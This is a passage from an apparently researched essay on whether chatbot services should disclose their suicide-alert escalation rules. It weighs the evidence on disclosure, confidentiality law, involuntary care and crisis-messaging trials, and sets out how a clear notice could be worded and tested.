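A test would need real conversations, a separate confidential measure of suicidal thoughts, and a comparison between users who saw a notice and similar users who did not. Raters who didn't know which users had seen the notice could record whether each conversation mentioned suicide explicitly, indirectly or not at all. Researchers could then run the same detection system on all the conversations. Without the comparison group, they might conclude that the notice led teenagers to hint when they would have done so anyway.

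Sehgal and colleagues showed that people will donate their ChatGPT histories and answer a questionnaire. A similar study could ask about suicidal thoughts and about when participants learned that alerts were possible. But people who fear alerts may be less willing to share their conversations, and a donated history leaves out anything they typed on another account. Zuromski and colleagues suggest giving high-risk adolescents a chatbot run by researchers and surveying them several times a day. If the researchers also randomly varied the notice about alerts, they could see whether it changed what participants wrote. However, teenagers who know that researchers are reading may already be more guarded than they would be at home.

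## Would keeping the escalation rules secret protect more people?

If some people hide suicidal thoughts because they expect an alert, a company could choose not to tell them that alerts exist. The argument for secrecy is that people disclose less when they are told about alerts, and the chatbot then misses the danger. Because alerts help the people they reach, the argument goes, a company that keeps its rules secret will save more lives than one that announces them.

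Telling people that their answers may be passed on may make them disclose less, but it doesn't always. National Guard soldiers reported about a third fewer suicidal thoughts when the answer could lead to a referral, but adolescents in an emergency department reported no fewer, on average, when they expected a follow-up. Such a warning probably reduces disclosure most among people who had assumed that nobody would find out and who can avoid the consequence by keeping quiet.

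A chatbot misses most of what people don't tell it, since even depression is hard to infer from ordinary conversation. But other people may still know about suicidal thoughts that someone hides from a chatbot. The Philadelphia study of families found that some parents know about suicidal thoughts that their child denies.

Whether alerts help the people they reach is harder to establish, because it depends on what parents, friends, doctors and police do next.

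### Does unwanted help prevent suicide?

No study seems to have tested whether a message to a parent or friend reduces suicide attempts. Most research on unwanted intervention is about involuntary hospitalisation, which is much more drastic.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) come closest to a fair test in *A Danger to Self and Others*. They studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an emergency department doctor decides whether to hospitalise someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some doctors hospitalise patients more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees depends largely on chance. Patients who see a stricter doctor should otherwise resemble those who see a more lenient one, so any difference in their later outcomes probably comes from the hospital stay.

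For patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release, hospitalisation raised the probability of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It also raised the probability of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Hospitalised patients were less likely to keep their jobs and earnings, which may explain part of the harm.

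These findings are preliminary, come from a single county, and don't apply to cases in which every doctor would make the same decision. The patients who avoided hospital had already been evaluated and usually left with a referral to outpatient care, so the study can't show whether the evaluation itself helped. Still, an alert could start the same process. Nearly half of the referrals in the county came from relatives and friends, and a frightened parent could easily make one, although few of the MMGuardian parents contacted emergency services.

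Other studies show how dangerous the period after a hospital stay is, but not why. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed 72,275 people discharged from involuntary care in Sweden between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.4 years, 2.9% died by suicide. The rate was highest in the first month, when about one in 400 patients died by suicide. Over five years, the rate was about 1.6 times that among psychiatric inpatients in general. But doctors detain people who are very ill and refuse care, so a high death rate afterwards doesn't show that detention caused the deaths. *Beyond risk*, an article on hospitalising suicidal people, adds that the danger may come partly from the sudden loss of structure on discharge and from delays in follow-up care.

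Hospital seems to help some people. In a study of 196,610 visits by suicidal American veterans to emergency departments and urgent care, those who had attempted suicide within the past day were less likely to attempt it again over the next year if they were admitted to hospital. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a research review, notes that the study found no such benefit for veterans who had suicidal thoughts without an attempt, or whose attempt was two to seven days old. Most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have probably not made an attempt that day. However, the veterans were mostly middle-aged men, and doctors had chosen whom to admit.

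In *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, Lundahl (2024) argues that the expected benefits of compulsory admission don't outweigh the harms for most suicidal patients, partly because nobody can predict suicide well. Of 500 patients rated high-risk by one of the better assessment tools, only one will die by suicide in the short term. Lundahl acknowledges that there are no controlled studies in either direction, and that some researchers attribute the deaths after hospitalisation mainly to how ill the patients were. She appeals to the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against a possible hazard before it is proven. But sending a suicidal person home is also a possible hazard, so the principle doesn't show which choice is better. In one study of discharged patients, those detained at their last admission were less likely to die by suicide.

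How people experience an intervention may matter too. Among 905 psychiatric inpatients, those who felt coerced at admission had 1.29 times the odds of attempting suicide in the year after discharge, after researchers adjusted for other differences. According to *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, up to 80% of involuntary patients report feeling coerced, but so do 22–25% of voluntary patients.

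Coercion doesn't always deter people from later care, though. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* reports that among 825 patients, feeling coerced made no difference to whether they continued treatment after discharge. *Involuntary admission in Norwegian adult psychiatric hospitals*, a review, cites two studies in which some patients later said they understood why coercion had been necessary.

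A message to a parent is much milder than detention in a hospital, so none of this research shows that alerts do harm. It does show that reaching someone doesn't necessarily help them.

### A worked example

The argument for secrecy can be put into numbers:

People reached = number at risk × share who disclose × share detected × share contacted

This example assumes that 1,000 users are at risk, that the service detects 80% of disclosures, and that it successfully contacts 40% of the people it detects. It also assumes that 60% of these users disclose if the rule is secret, 40% if the company announces it, and 30% if they discover that the company hid it.

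| Situation | Share who disclose | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is secret and nobody has found out | 60% | 192 |
| The company announces the rule | 40% | 128 |
| Users have discovered the secret | 30% | 96 |

The drop from 60% to 40% is close to the drop among the National Guard soldiers, and 40% is close to the share of people whom Sona's clinicians reached in July. The 30% figure is a guess.

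While the escalation rules stay secret, the service reaches 64 more people than it would if it told users about them. After users discover the rules, it reaches 32 fewer. Keeping the rules secret therefore increases the total number of people reached only if they stay secret for more than a third of the period. If users find out after a year, two years of distrust cancel the gain.

This result depends on people disclosing less after discovering the secret rules than they would have if the company had told them from the start. If disclosure fell only to 40% after discovery, the service would reach 128 people, as many as with notice, so secrecy could never do worse by this count. If disclosure fell to 20%, the rules would have to stay secret for more than half the period for the service to reach more people than it would with notice.

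The survey by Fox and colleagues offers weak evidence that a breach of trust has lasting effects. Teenagers whose therapists had told parents without the teenager's agreement were more likely to hide things afterwards. The distrust could also spread, for example to helplines or other chatbots that had never hidden anything, and the calculation leaves this out.

### Changing the assumptions

Telling users the escalation rules could reassure some of them. Suppose that half of the 1,000 users assume nobody will find out, and 80% of them disclose suicidal thoughts. The other half fear that the company will call the police, and only 40% of them disclose. Overall disclosure is 60%, as before. The company then explains that it would message one friend the user has chosen and would not call the police. Disclosure falls to 50% among those who had assumed privacy but rises to 60% among those who had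 feared the police. The service then reaches 176 people, and the rules would have to stay secret for more than five-sixths of the period for secrecy to reach more. If telling users raised overall disclosure to 65%, the service would reach 208 people, more than secrecy would reach even if nobody ever found out the rules.

The example also treats every contact as equally useful. But the 64 extra people the service reaches through secrecy are those who would have kept quiet if they had known the rule. Some of them overestimate the danger of an alert, while others have good reason to avoid one, such as a teenager whose father is violent. If contact did these 64 people as much harm as good, secrecy would have no benefit even while it lasted. However, they might also include people who would have kept quiet because they intend to die and don't want anyone to stop them, and contact could matter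 most to them.

False alarms make alerts less valuable but don't necessarily favour either policy. Suppose the service sends 100 of them under each policy, and each false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a useful contact does good. Every total in the table then falls by the equivalent of 25 useful contacts, so the differences stay the same. But secrecy would probably lead to more false alarms, because a novelist who doesn't know that staff may review the chat has no reason to explain that she is writing fiction.

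A supportive conversation may help someone even if nobody else learns of it. Suppose it is worth a quarter as much as a useful contact, and everyone who discloses has one. Secrecy then scores 342 while it holds (192 from contacts and 150 from conversations) and 171 after discovery (96 + 75). Notice scores 228 (128 + 100), so secrecy must still hold for more than a third of the period to score higher. The value of the conversation doesn't affect the choice between secret and open alerts, because conversations and contacts are both proportional to the number of people who disclose.

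But it does affect the choice between open alerts and no alerts. If 60% of users would also disclose to a service that truthfully promised never to alert anyone, that service would score 150, less than the 228 for open alerts. It would do better only if a conversation were worth more than 64% as much as a contact. That seems a lot to expect of current chatbots, given how many suicidal participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues reported harmful responses.

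The number of lives saved would also be much smaller than the number of people reached. If one in 500 people at high risk dies by suicide in the short term, as Lundahl reports, about 0.13 of the 64 extra people would have died soon without a contact. By Robert Litman's estimate of three or four in a hundred over a couple of years, the figure is about two. Even then, a contact would have to prevent every death to save that many lives. A small difference per thousand users could still matter a great deal for a service with more than a million suicidal users a week, but it could easily disappear, for instance if alerts harmed a few of the people they reached.

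### Why the rule would come out

Alerts can reveal the rule to the people they are about. A mother who receives one will probably ask her daughter about it, and the daughter will wonder how she knew. Even if the mother says nothing, a sudden interest in her daughter's mood the day after a conversation about suicide is a strong hint. In the example, 192 people and everyone wrongly flagged would have a chance to work out the rule. The more people the service reached, the sooner others would learn the rule.

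People would tell each other what they had learned about the rules, as Reddit users did when ChatGPT's answers on mental health changed. Those users had only their own conversations to go on. An alert that reached someone's parents would be much better evidence of what the rules are, and many more people would probably read a post about it.

Parental alerts also can't be kept completely secret, because somebody has to link the accounts. OpenAI and Meta advertise the feature to parents, and journalists report on it. A company could try to tell only parents, but it would be relying on millions of them to keep quiet, even in arguments with their children.

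California already requires some operators to publish their suicide protocols, which makes secrecy even harder. Where no such law applies, a lawsuit after a death could expose internal rules, or employees could describe them to the press.

The rules would also be hard to keep secret because some users will ask the chatbot directly whether it would tell anyone. If it lied, an alert would later reveal the lie to the user. If it refused to answer, many users would take that as a yes. If it answered truthfully, the rules would no longer be secret.

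Even if the rules stayed secret, secrecy would not correct the fears of users who already expect the worst, so users would still disclose less than if everyone believed their conversations were private.

Companies are more likely to publish a rule where few people will see it than to hide it completely, and this could achieve much of what secrecy is meant to. Several of Sona's participants, for example, did not expect the contact that the notice had described. A company that relies on people not reading its help pages can truthfully say it disclosed its rules, but a user who learns about them from her father will probably feel as deceived as if they had been secret.

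### Confidentiality and the duty to protect

Therapists have argued for decades about when to break confidentiality, mostly in response to a 1969 murder. That year Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he would kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten.

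*In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality* (Kipnis, 2003) argues that doctors should never report such threats without the patient's permission. Kipnis first argues that a promise of confidentiality is "fraudulent" if doctors make exceptions they don't mention. Doctors who may report something therefore have to explain in advance what they will pass on, to whom, and what could happen as a result.

Kipnis then divides patients who know the rule into two groups. Some are willing to let others know about the threat, so a doctor can get their permission and does not need a rule that allows reporting without it. The rest will not reveal it to a doctor who might report them, so the doctor has nothing to report and no chance to treat them or persuade them to give up a weapon or go into hospital. Kipnis concludes that a duty to report makes it less likely that anyone will protect the intended victim.

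Someone who favours secrecy could accept most of this reasoning and argue that unwilling patients keep quiet only because they know the rule, so they would speak, and be reported, if it were secret. Kipnis rejects secrecy as dishonest. His argument therefore challenges both open and secret alerts, and the honest alternative he offers is to have no alerts without consent.

But his two groups leave out people who are ambivalent or change their minds. The Sona participant who ignored clinicians' calls texted one of them about concrete plans despite the notice, yet refused a safety plan. If many suicidal people are like this, an open rule can protect some whom a rule based purely on consent would miss. Kipnis also limits his argument to adults who threaten other people and seek treatment voluntarily, and sets aside children whose parents bring them.

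Some statistical evidence supports his prediction that reporting duties do harm. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, and estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 5%. An earlier paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws, but no effect among adults.

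The suicide result is hard to interpret. The laws concern threats to kill someone else, which few suicidal teenagers make, and it isn't obvious why the laws would deter teenagers but not adults. States with and without them may also have differed in other ways that affected teenage suicide. Edwards's results are a reason to worry about alerts. But even if the laws did cause the increase, he compared having a reporting duty with not having one, so his results don't show that the duty would have been safer if patients hadn't known about it.

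*Medical confidentiality* (1986), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, calls confidentiality an absolute obligation and argues that the harms of breaching it can't be measured against the possible benefits. On this view, the decision shouldn't depend on whether the service reaches 192 people or 128. The obvious objection is that a therapist who follows this rule may have to let someone die when a phone call could have saved them.

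Those who defend a duty to protect life find that unacceptable. They can point out that suicidal crises often pass, and that people who contact a service about suicide are usually ambivalent about dying. But the Tarasoff ruling doesn't transfer easily to suicide. Tarasoff did not know about the danger and could not protect herself, whereas a suicidal person is both the person in danger and the patient whose confidence the therapist would break. Intervening against a suicidal person's wishes needs a different justification, such as that they can't decide rationally at the moment or would later be glad of the help.

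American states differ on whether therapists must disclose a threat of suicide. According to *Common law versus statute*, an older survey of these laws, New Jersey imposes a duty to warn, while Minnesota and Oklahoma let therapists choose.

### Do parents have a right to know?

Griffin (2011), a lawyer for a Californian therapists' association, describes *Bellah v. Greenson*, which a California court decided in 1978. After an adolescent girl died by suicide, her parents sued her psychiatrist, partly because he had not told them about her risky behaviour during treatment. They believed they could have prevented her death if they had known.

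The court held that the psychiatrist had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent her suicide, but not a duty to tell her parents what she had said in confidence. It reasoned that a general duty to disclose signs of suicidal thoughts "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment". Griffin adds that telling parents could damage the patient's relationship with the therapist and so increase the risk of suicide. Californian law leaves the decision to the therapist, who knows the patient and may still break confidentiality when they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

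A chatbot company can't make that judgement in the same way. Its reviewers haven't met the teenager, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care and legal limits on when to act, while AI systems do not. This arguably gives parents a stronger claim to know, because a teenager who confides only in a chatbot has no professional looking after her, unlike one in treatment. Parents are also responsible for getting her care. Their claim is probably stronger for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, and Saltz and Leibowicz list the difference between these ages among the questions companies have yet to resolve.

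Parents' right to know about a danger doesn't include a right to keep the alerts secret from their child. A parent might reply that a teenager who is warned about the alerts will hide her suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, so the parent won't find out. That could be true in some families, but the case for secrecy would then depend on the same uncertain figures as before. Secrecy is also riskier for the parent than for the company, because a teenager who learns that her mother helped keep the secret may stop trusting her.

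Apart from its effect on how many people disclose, notice matters because people can't consent to a rule they don't know about. They also bear the consequences of an alert, and often know more about those consequences than the company does. A woman who is afraid of losing custody of her child, or a boy whose parents would throw him out for being gay, can use an accurate notice to decide where to look for help. If the rule is secret, the company makes that decision for them without knowing about these risks.

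A company can respect users and still send alerts, since someone can agree while well that a friend should be told about a crisis, even if she objects during it. Protecting life does not in itself require secrecy either, because a therapist can explain the rules in the first session and still act on them later. Secrecy would be defensible only if it clearly protected many more people and there were no honest way to protect them. The evidence is too weak to establish either condition.

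### Publishing the policy but not the triggers

A company can explain its alert policy without publishing the classifier's triggers, such as the features it uses and the score at which it flags a conversation. The policy covers what a user needs to know to decide whether to disclose suicidal thoughts: that staff may read a conversation, what kind of danger leads to an alert, who receives it, what it contains, and whether the company might contact the police.

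A company has good reasons to keep the triggers private. Some suicidal people try to get around safeguards, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who did so while actively suicidal. Publishing the exact triggers would show people like him what to avoid, and would be of little use to someone who only wants to know whether her father will hear about a bad week. A published list would also go out of date whenever the company changed its model. Writing one may not be possible, since a classifier that is itself a language model, like Sona's, has no fixed set of trigger words.

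Kipnis requires doctors to say what they will pass on, to whom, and what could happen as a result. A company can meet that standard without revealing any triggers, but a phrase like "signs of acute distress" is too vague, because a user can't tell from it whether a passing wish to be dead would count.

A clear policy can help people conceal suicidal thoughts, as it did for Blanchard's client, who hid her plans because she knew they would trigger a report. Keeping the triggers secret doesn't remove this risk, and a vaguer policy may also lead people with passing thoughts to keep quiet for fear of an alert that the company would never have sent.

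Some technical details should be public along with the policy because people rely on them. A parent who links accounts during a crisis needs to know that OpenAI's alerts don't work for about the first three hours, even though a teenager could take advantage of the delay. Parents also need to know how often alerts fail to arrive, because a parent who believes the service will catch every crisis may watch less closely.

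Keeping the triggers private also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company follows its own policy, or to settle disputes such as the one between Common Sense Media and OpenAI over missing alerts. A company could let independent researchers test the classifier if they agreed not to publish the triggers. The researchers could then report how often it misses serious disclosures and how often it flags harmless ones, without revealing how to avoid detection.

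## How can a service be open about escalation and lose fewer disclosures?

A company that publishes its escalation policy still has to decide how to word the notice, when to show it, how much say users get over an alert, and how the chatbot should respond to a disclosure. Nobody appears to have tested how these choices affect what people tell a chatbot about suicide. The closest evidence comes from trials of ways to encourage people in distress to contact crisis services, and from studies of what young people and those who work with them want.

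### Saying what leads to what

People who expect the police or a hospital stay after any mention of suicide may say more if the notice specifies the response to each kind of disclosure. For example, a passing wish to be dead might lead only to a supportive reply, while a suicide plan might lead to human review and a message to one person. Some of the therapy clients in Blanchard's survey asked for rules like this. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, which draws on online discussions among 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 with recent suicidal thoughts, recommends that services explain how and when they decide to break confidentiality. It also recommends explaining how a helpline differs from the emergency services, so that users know which to contact. The best experimental support comes from the video trial with veterans, who were less hesitant after a fuller explanation, though they were only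 imagining a disclosure.

Any reassurance has to be true. Going by its help pages, OpenAI could tell users that it doesn't call the police over a chat about suicide. It couldn't promise that police won't come, because a frightened parent or friend might call them. Meta couldn't give the first assurance for long, because it plans to contact emergency services about some chats. Meta also alerts parents when in doubt, so an honest notice would have to say that even an unclear remark can lead to an alert.

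Accurate wording can still frighten people. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people. One reply mentioned that school staff are mandatory reporters, meaning the law requires them to report suspected abuse. One practitioner thought this was true but would probably "scare a kid into not seeking help". The practitioners didn't always make clear whether they wanted chatbots to leave such information out or to phrase it better. Explaining what a report leads to might help, but Cha and colleagues did not ask any young people how they would react.

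### Trials that tried to correct people's fears

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested short corrective messages in 2017 on Koko, an anonymous service where users post about their problems and support one another. The service randomly assigned users to two groups when they joined. The trial compared the 1,580 users whom a classifier and human moderators later flagged as possibly in a crisis.

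All participants saw a list of crisis services. The 775 in the treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use the list, and only about a fifth said "very likely". The rest could choose from a menu of concerns and read a short reply to each. The most common concern was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%).

Only 652 people answered the follow-up hours later. Among them, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used one, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, but the difference is still statistically significant. These figures are self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

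The reply about the police is hard to recommend as worded. It said lifelines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases, but the 988 Lifeline's later figures were higher, especially for calls involving imminent risk. The reply was therefore most misleading for the people most likely to get an unwanted visit. An accurate version would have to mention imminent-risk calls, and might persuade fewer people.

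The trial also shows that people may deny a crisis after a chatbot has detected one. When Koko's bot asked what was wrong, about a third of the 1,580 said they weren't in a crisis, either because the system had made a mistake or because they had posted about someone else. Yet 40.7% of those who had reported a mistake and answered the follow-up said they had since used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some denials were inaccurate, perhaps because people feared the police or wanted to cope alone.

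A Dutch trial modelled on this one had a less encouraging result. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and said they were not very likely to contact a counsellor. Nearly all of the 1,222 participants chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then got a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half got the website's usual advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the tailored group rated their likelihood of making contact later 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale.

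One difference between the two trials may explain their results. On Koko, only the treatment group had to think about whether they would seek help and what was stopping them, while in the Dutch trial both groups did. Normally fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, but about a third of those who finished the trial used the link, whichever text they saw. Asking people why they are reluctant may therefore do more than correcting what they believe. This is only a guess, because people who volunteer for a trial and finish it may be more willing to seek help, and the trial put the link in front of them. The Dutch list of reasons also didn't include the police, so the trial didn't test whether correcting that fear works.

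*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect among people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Of those who received a one-minute interactive response, 78% said they used the resources it offered, compared with 39% of those who received only a hotline number. Hopelessness also fell more in the interactive group over the next ten minutes. But the trial tested the interactive response as a whole, so it doesn't show which part helped. Morris was again one of the researchers. None of the three trials measured whether people told the chatbot or website more about their suicidal thoughts.

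### When to tell people

A notice at sign-up reaches people before they have disclosed anything, so they can still choose whether to do so. For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues held online workshops with 32 young people about a chatbot for Australian mental health services. The participants wanted an introduction that explained how the chatbot works and what happens to their data. But someone who signs up for a chatbot to get help with an essay may have forgotten the notice by the time they are in distress.

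A reminder about alerts when a user first shows distress is easier to remember and still comes before most of what they might say, but it could also end the conversation. A message just before an alert comes too late to help the user decide whether to disclose, but it lets them speak first to whoever will be alerted, as ChatGPT's message to adults with a trusted contact does.

*Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* recommends explaining privacy at several points before and during use. A service could show a short notice at sign-up, one sentence when distress first appears, and a specific message before any alert. Repeating the full text each time would probably annoy people, as repeated helpline numbers do. The reminders should stay inside the chat, because some of the young adults worried about others seeing messages about suicide on their phones. No study has compared these three moments,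 and the best one may be different for someone who has never mentioned suicide than for someone who mentions it every week.

### Who hears, and how much

Users who can choose who is alerted can keep the alert from the person they most fear telling. OpenAI offers this choice only to adults. A service could let teenagers name an aunt or a school counsellor instead of a parent, which would matter most to those whose homes are unsafe.

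The service shouldn't accept just any adult as a contact, though. In one of the messages invented for the study by Cha and colleagues, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A teenager like this might well name the partner, so the service would need some way to check contacts. A parent may also object on learning that someone else would hear first. Nobody seems to have tried such an arrangement.

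Users could also see the message before it goes out, or help write it. One of the young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* said she would be more likely to use her safety plan, a written list of ways to cope and people to contact, if those people already knew what it meant when she reached out, because she wouldn't have to explain herself in the middle of a crisis. Agreeing on an alert's wording on a calm day could also spare users that explanation. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that adolescents who made a crisis plan by chat were more likely to use it afterwards than those who made one in person. But another of the young adults was still afraid to contact the people she might put in her plan, so a choice made in advance doesn't remove the fear.

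The workshop participants wanted to keep their raw conversations private and decide for themselves whether to share them, but thought clinicians should have access to what the AI inferred, including signs of risk. Poulsen and colleagues say this would give young people a private space to say what they feel while still allowing clinicians to act. Some participants worried that seeing the AI's predictions of decline could put people off the chatbot and mental health services, but most thought withholding the information would be worse.

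Companies already do something similar when they alert parents without sending a transcript, or send them a list of topics, as Meta does. This keeps details private, such as what a girl wrote about her boyfriend or her parents, but it still reveals that she is suicidal, which may be what she wants to hide. A summary may also be wrong, and a clinician who can't see the conversation can only check by asking the patient. The participants who gave their ages were 18 to 30, and they were talking about clinicians in a service they had approached, so their support for sharing risk information doesn't extend to messages to parents.

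The main argument against user control is that it can delay urgent help. Someone who is about to act may refuse an alert, rewrite it until it sounds harmless or name a contact who never answers. Both groups arguing for more control accept some limit. The workshop participants acknowledged that clinical standards, as well as users' wishes, should govern how a chatbot handles risk. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

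One compromise is to let users choose in advance who would receive an alert and what it would say, but not let them block it once reviewers judge the danger to be immediate. In less urgent cases, a user might have ten minutes to contact the person herself before the company does. That is short compared with OpenAI's one-hour target for human review, but it would be too long for someone in immediate danger. The company would have to explain the exception for immediate danger in its notice, or users would feel cheated when it applied.

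### How the chatbot responds

A service can promise in a notice that people may talk about suicide, but they will judge it by what happens when they do. The practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues praised replies that acknowledged the young person's pain and asked questions before giving advice, and criticised those that listed steps too soon. One feared that a bare refusal would confirm a lonely teenager's belief that there was nobody to turn to. Adults in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues also preferred acknowledgement before resources. The practitioners saw only single replies to invented messages, so they couldn't tell whether a better reply would lead a teenager to say more.

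People who wouldn't bring up suicidal thoughts themselves may disclose them when asked directly. Teenagers were more likely to have told professionals who had asked, and far more of Sona's users reported suicidal thoughts on its questionnaire than raised them in conversation. A chatbot could ask about suicide and, if the user turns down outside help, ask what makes talking to a person hard. If the user answers "they'd call the police," the service can address that fear.

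Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies limit their liability by having chatbots refuse to engage or give a standard hotline referral when someone seems to be in crisis, even though the user may have nobody else to talk to. They propose modelling chatbots on "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders who learn to recognise a crisis, listen and connect people to help. Such a chatbot would ask about risk directly, keep talking before and during a referral, help the user practise a call to a crisis line and be open about its privacy rules. The proposal is for adults and older adolescents, and the paper calls for stricter safeguards for younger children.

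The paper argues this without testing it and offers little evidence of what motivates companies. Its concern does apply to alerts, though, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to alert in doubtful cases and to word its notice so broadly that nothing it does could contradict it. The paper suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines, which could include a precisely worded notice. Seven of the paper's 14 authors work or recently worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot and would benefit from such protection. Liability can also push companies to do more, since OpenAI launched its parental alerts about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.

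### A vague notice and an exact one

Suppose that a service for teenagers alerts one adult in cases of serious danger, lets users choose that adult from an approved list, and doesn't call the police. It could describe its rules vaguely:

> We care about your wellbeing. If we detect signs of distress, we may take appropriate steps to keep you safe, including notifying others.

Or it could be exact:

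> You can talk about suicidal thoughts here. We'll contact the adult named in your settings only if we think you're in serious danger, for example because you plan to end your life. If our system flags a chat, a trained staff member reads it before we decide whether to contact them. We'll tell you before we send them a message, and you can add to it. It will say that we're worried about suicide, but it won't include your chat. We don't contact the police or a hospital, though the adult might. If that adult isn't safe for you, you can choose another in settings. Alerts can be late or fail. If you might hurt yourself, call or text 988.

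A frightened 15-year-old could read the vague notice in many ways. "Distress" might include crying over an exam. "Others" could mean her father, her school or the police, and "appropriate steps" could mean a hospital. If she has already told the chatbot that she wishes she were dead, she can't tell whether someone is on the way. She might assume the worst and say nothing more, or dismiss the notice as empty corporate language.

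From the exact notice, she could infer that a passing wish to be dead probably won't reach her father, that nobody will send him what she wrote about him, and that she can name her aunt instead. She could also infer that telling the chatbot about a plan would lead to a message, and so keep the plan to herself. If she had assumed that no human would read her chats, the exact notice might frighten her more than the vague one. It lets her make a better-informed decision, but she may still not disclose.

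The possibility of an alert belongs at the start of the notice, next to the permission to talk, because practitioners told Cha and colleagues that younger users may not read past the first paragraph of a long reply. If the notice began with reassurance alone, a girl who stopped reading there would misunderstand the rules.

### An experiment to choose between them

A company could randomly assign new users to the vague notice, the exact notice, or the exact notice with a one-sentence reminder when distress first appears. Detection, human review and alerts would be the same for everyone, so any difference in disclosure would come from the notice.

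The researchers would have to compare everyone they had assigned, not only people whose chats the classifier flagged. The Koko trial could include only flagged users because its messages came after flagging. A notice at sign-up can change who gets flagged, so comparing only flagged users could miss its effect.

Suppose that 13% of the trial's participants have suicidal thoughts, as in Sona's April group, and that half of those who see one notice disclose them, compared with 40% of those who see another. That would be 65 disclosures per 1,000 people in the first group and 52 in the second. The trial would need about 5,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If fewer people raised suicide unprompted, it would need more participants, which a large chatbot company could easily find. Because random assignment makes the groups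 similar, the researchers could compare the notices without asking anyone whether they were suicidal.

Researchers would have to ask people directly to learn who stayed silent and whether they had milder thoughts or serious plans. Asking raises the same problem that prevented researchers in the adolescent prevention trial from keeping answers confidential. The Dutch trial avoided it by collecting no names or IP addresses and pointing participants to the helpline. A subgroup could answer an anonymous questionnaire in the same way, but researchers could not contact anyone in danger or match the answers to a person's chats.

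As well as measuring disclosure, the researchers should ask people a week and three months later whether they had talked to a professional, a relative or a friend, whether they had wanted to, and whether police had come or they had gone to hospital against their will. If the exact notice led to fewer disclosures but more people getting help they accepted, it could still be better. On Koko, the people who didn't answer the follow-up were slightly more likely to be at high risk, although this could have been chance. Researchers in a new trial would need to work harder to reach people who don't respond.

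Koko's users had agreed to research only by accepting its general terms, and Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such experiments. A trial of notices should ask for explicit consent, but a consent form that described the alerts would give every group the exact notice. Participants could instead agree to see one of several true explanations of the service's safety rules. Each explanation would link to the full policy, and crisis numbers would always be visible. An independent board could stop the trial if one group fared worse, and everyone would get the exact notice at the end.

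Starting with adults would be safest, but their answers wouldn't settle what to tell a 15-year-old. Requiring parents' consent would exclude many of the teenagers who have the most to fear from an alert, so an ethics committee would have to decide whether some could take part without it, as in the survey by Fox and colleagues.
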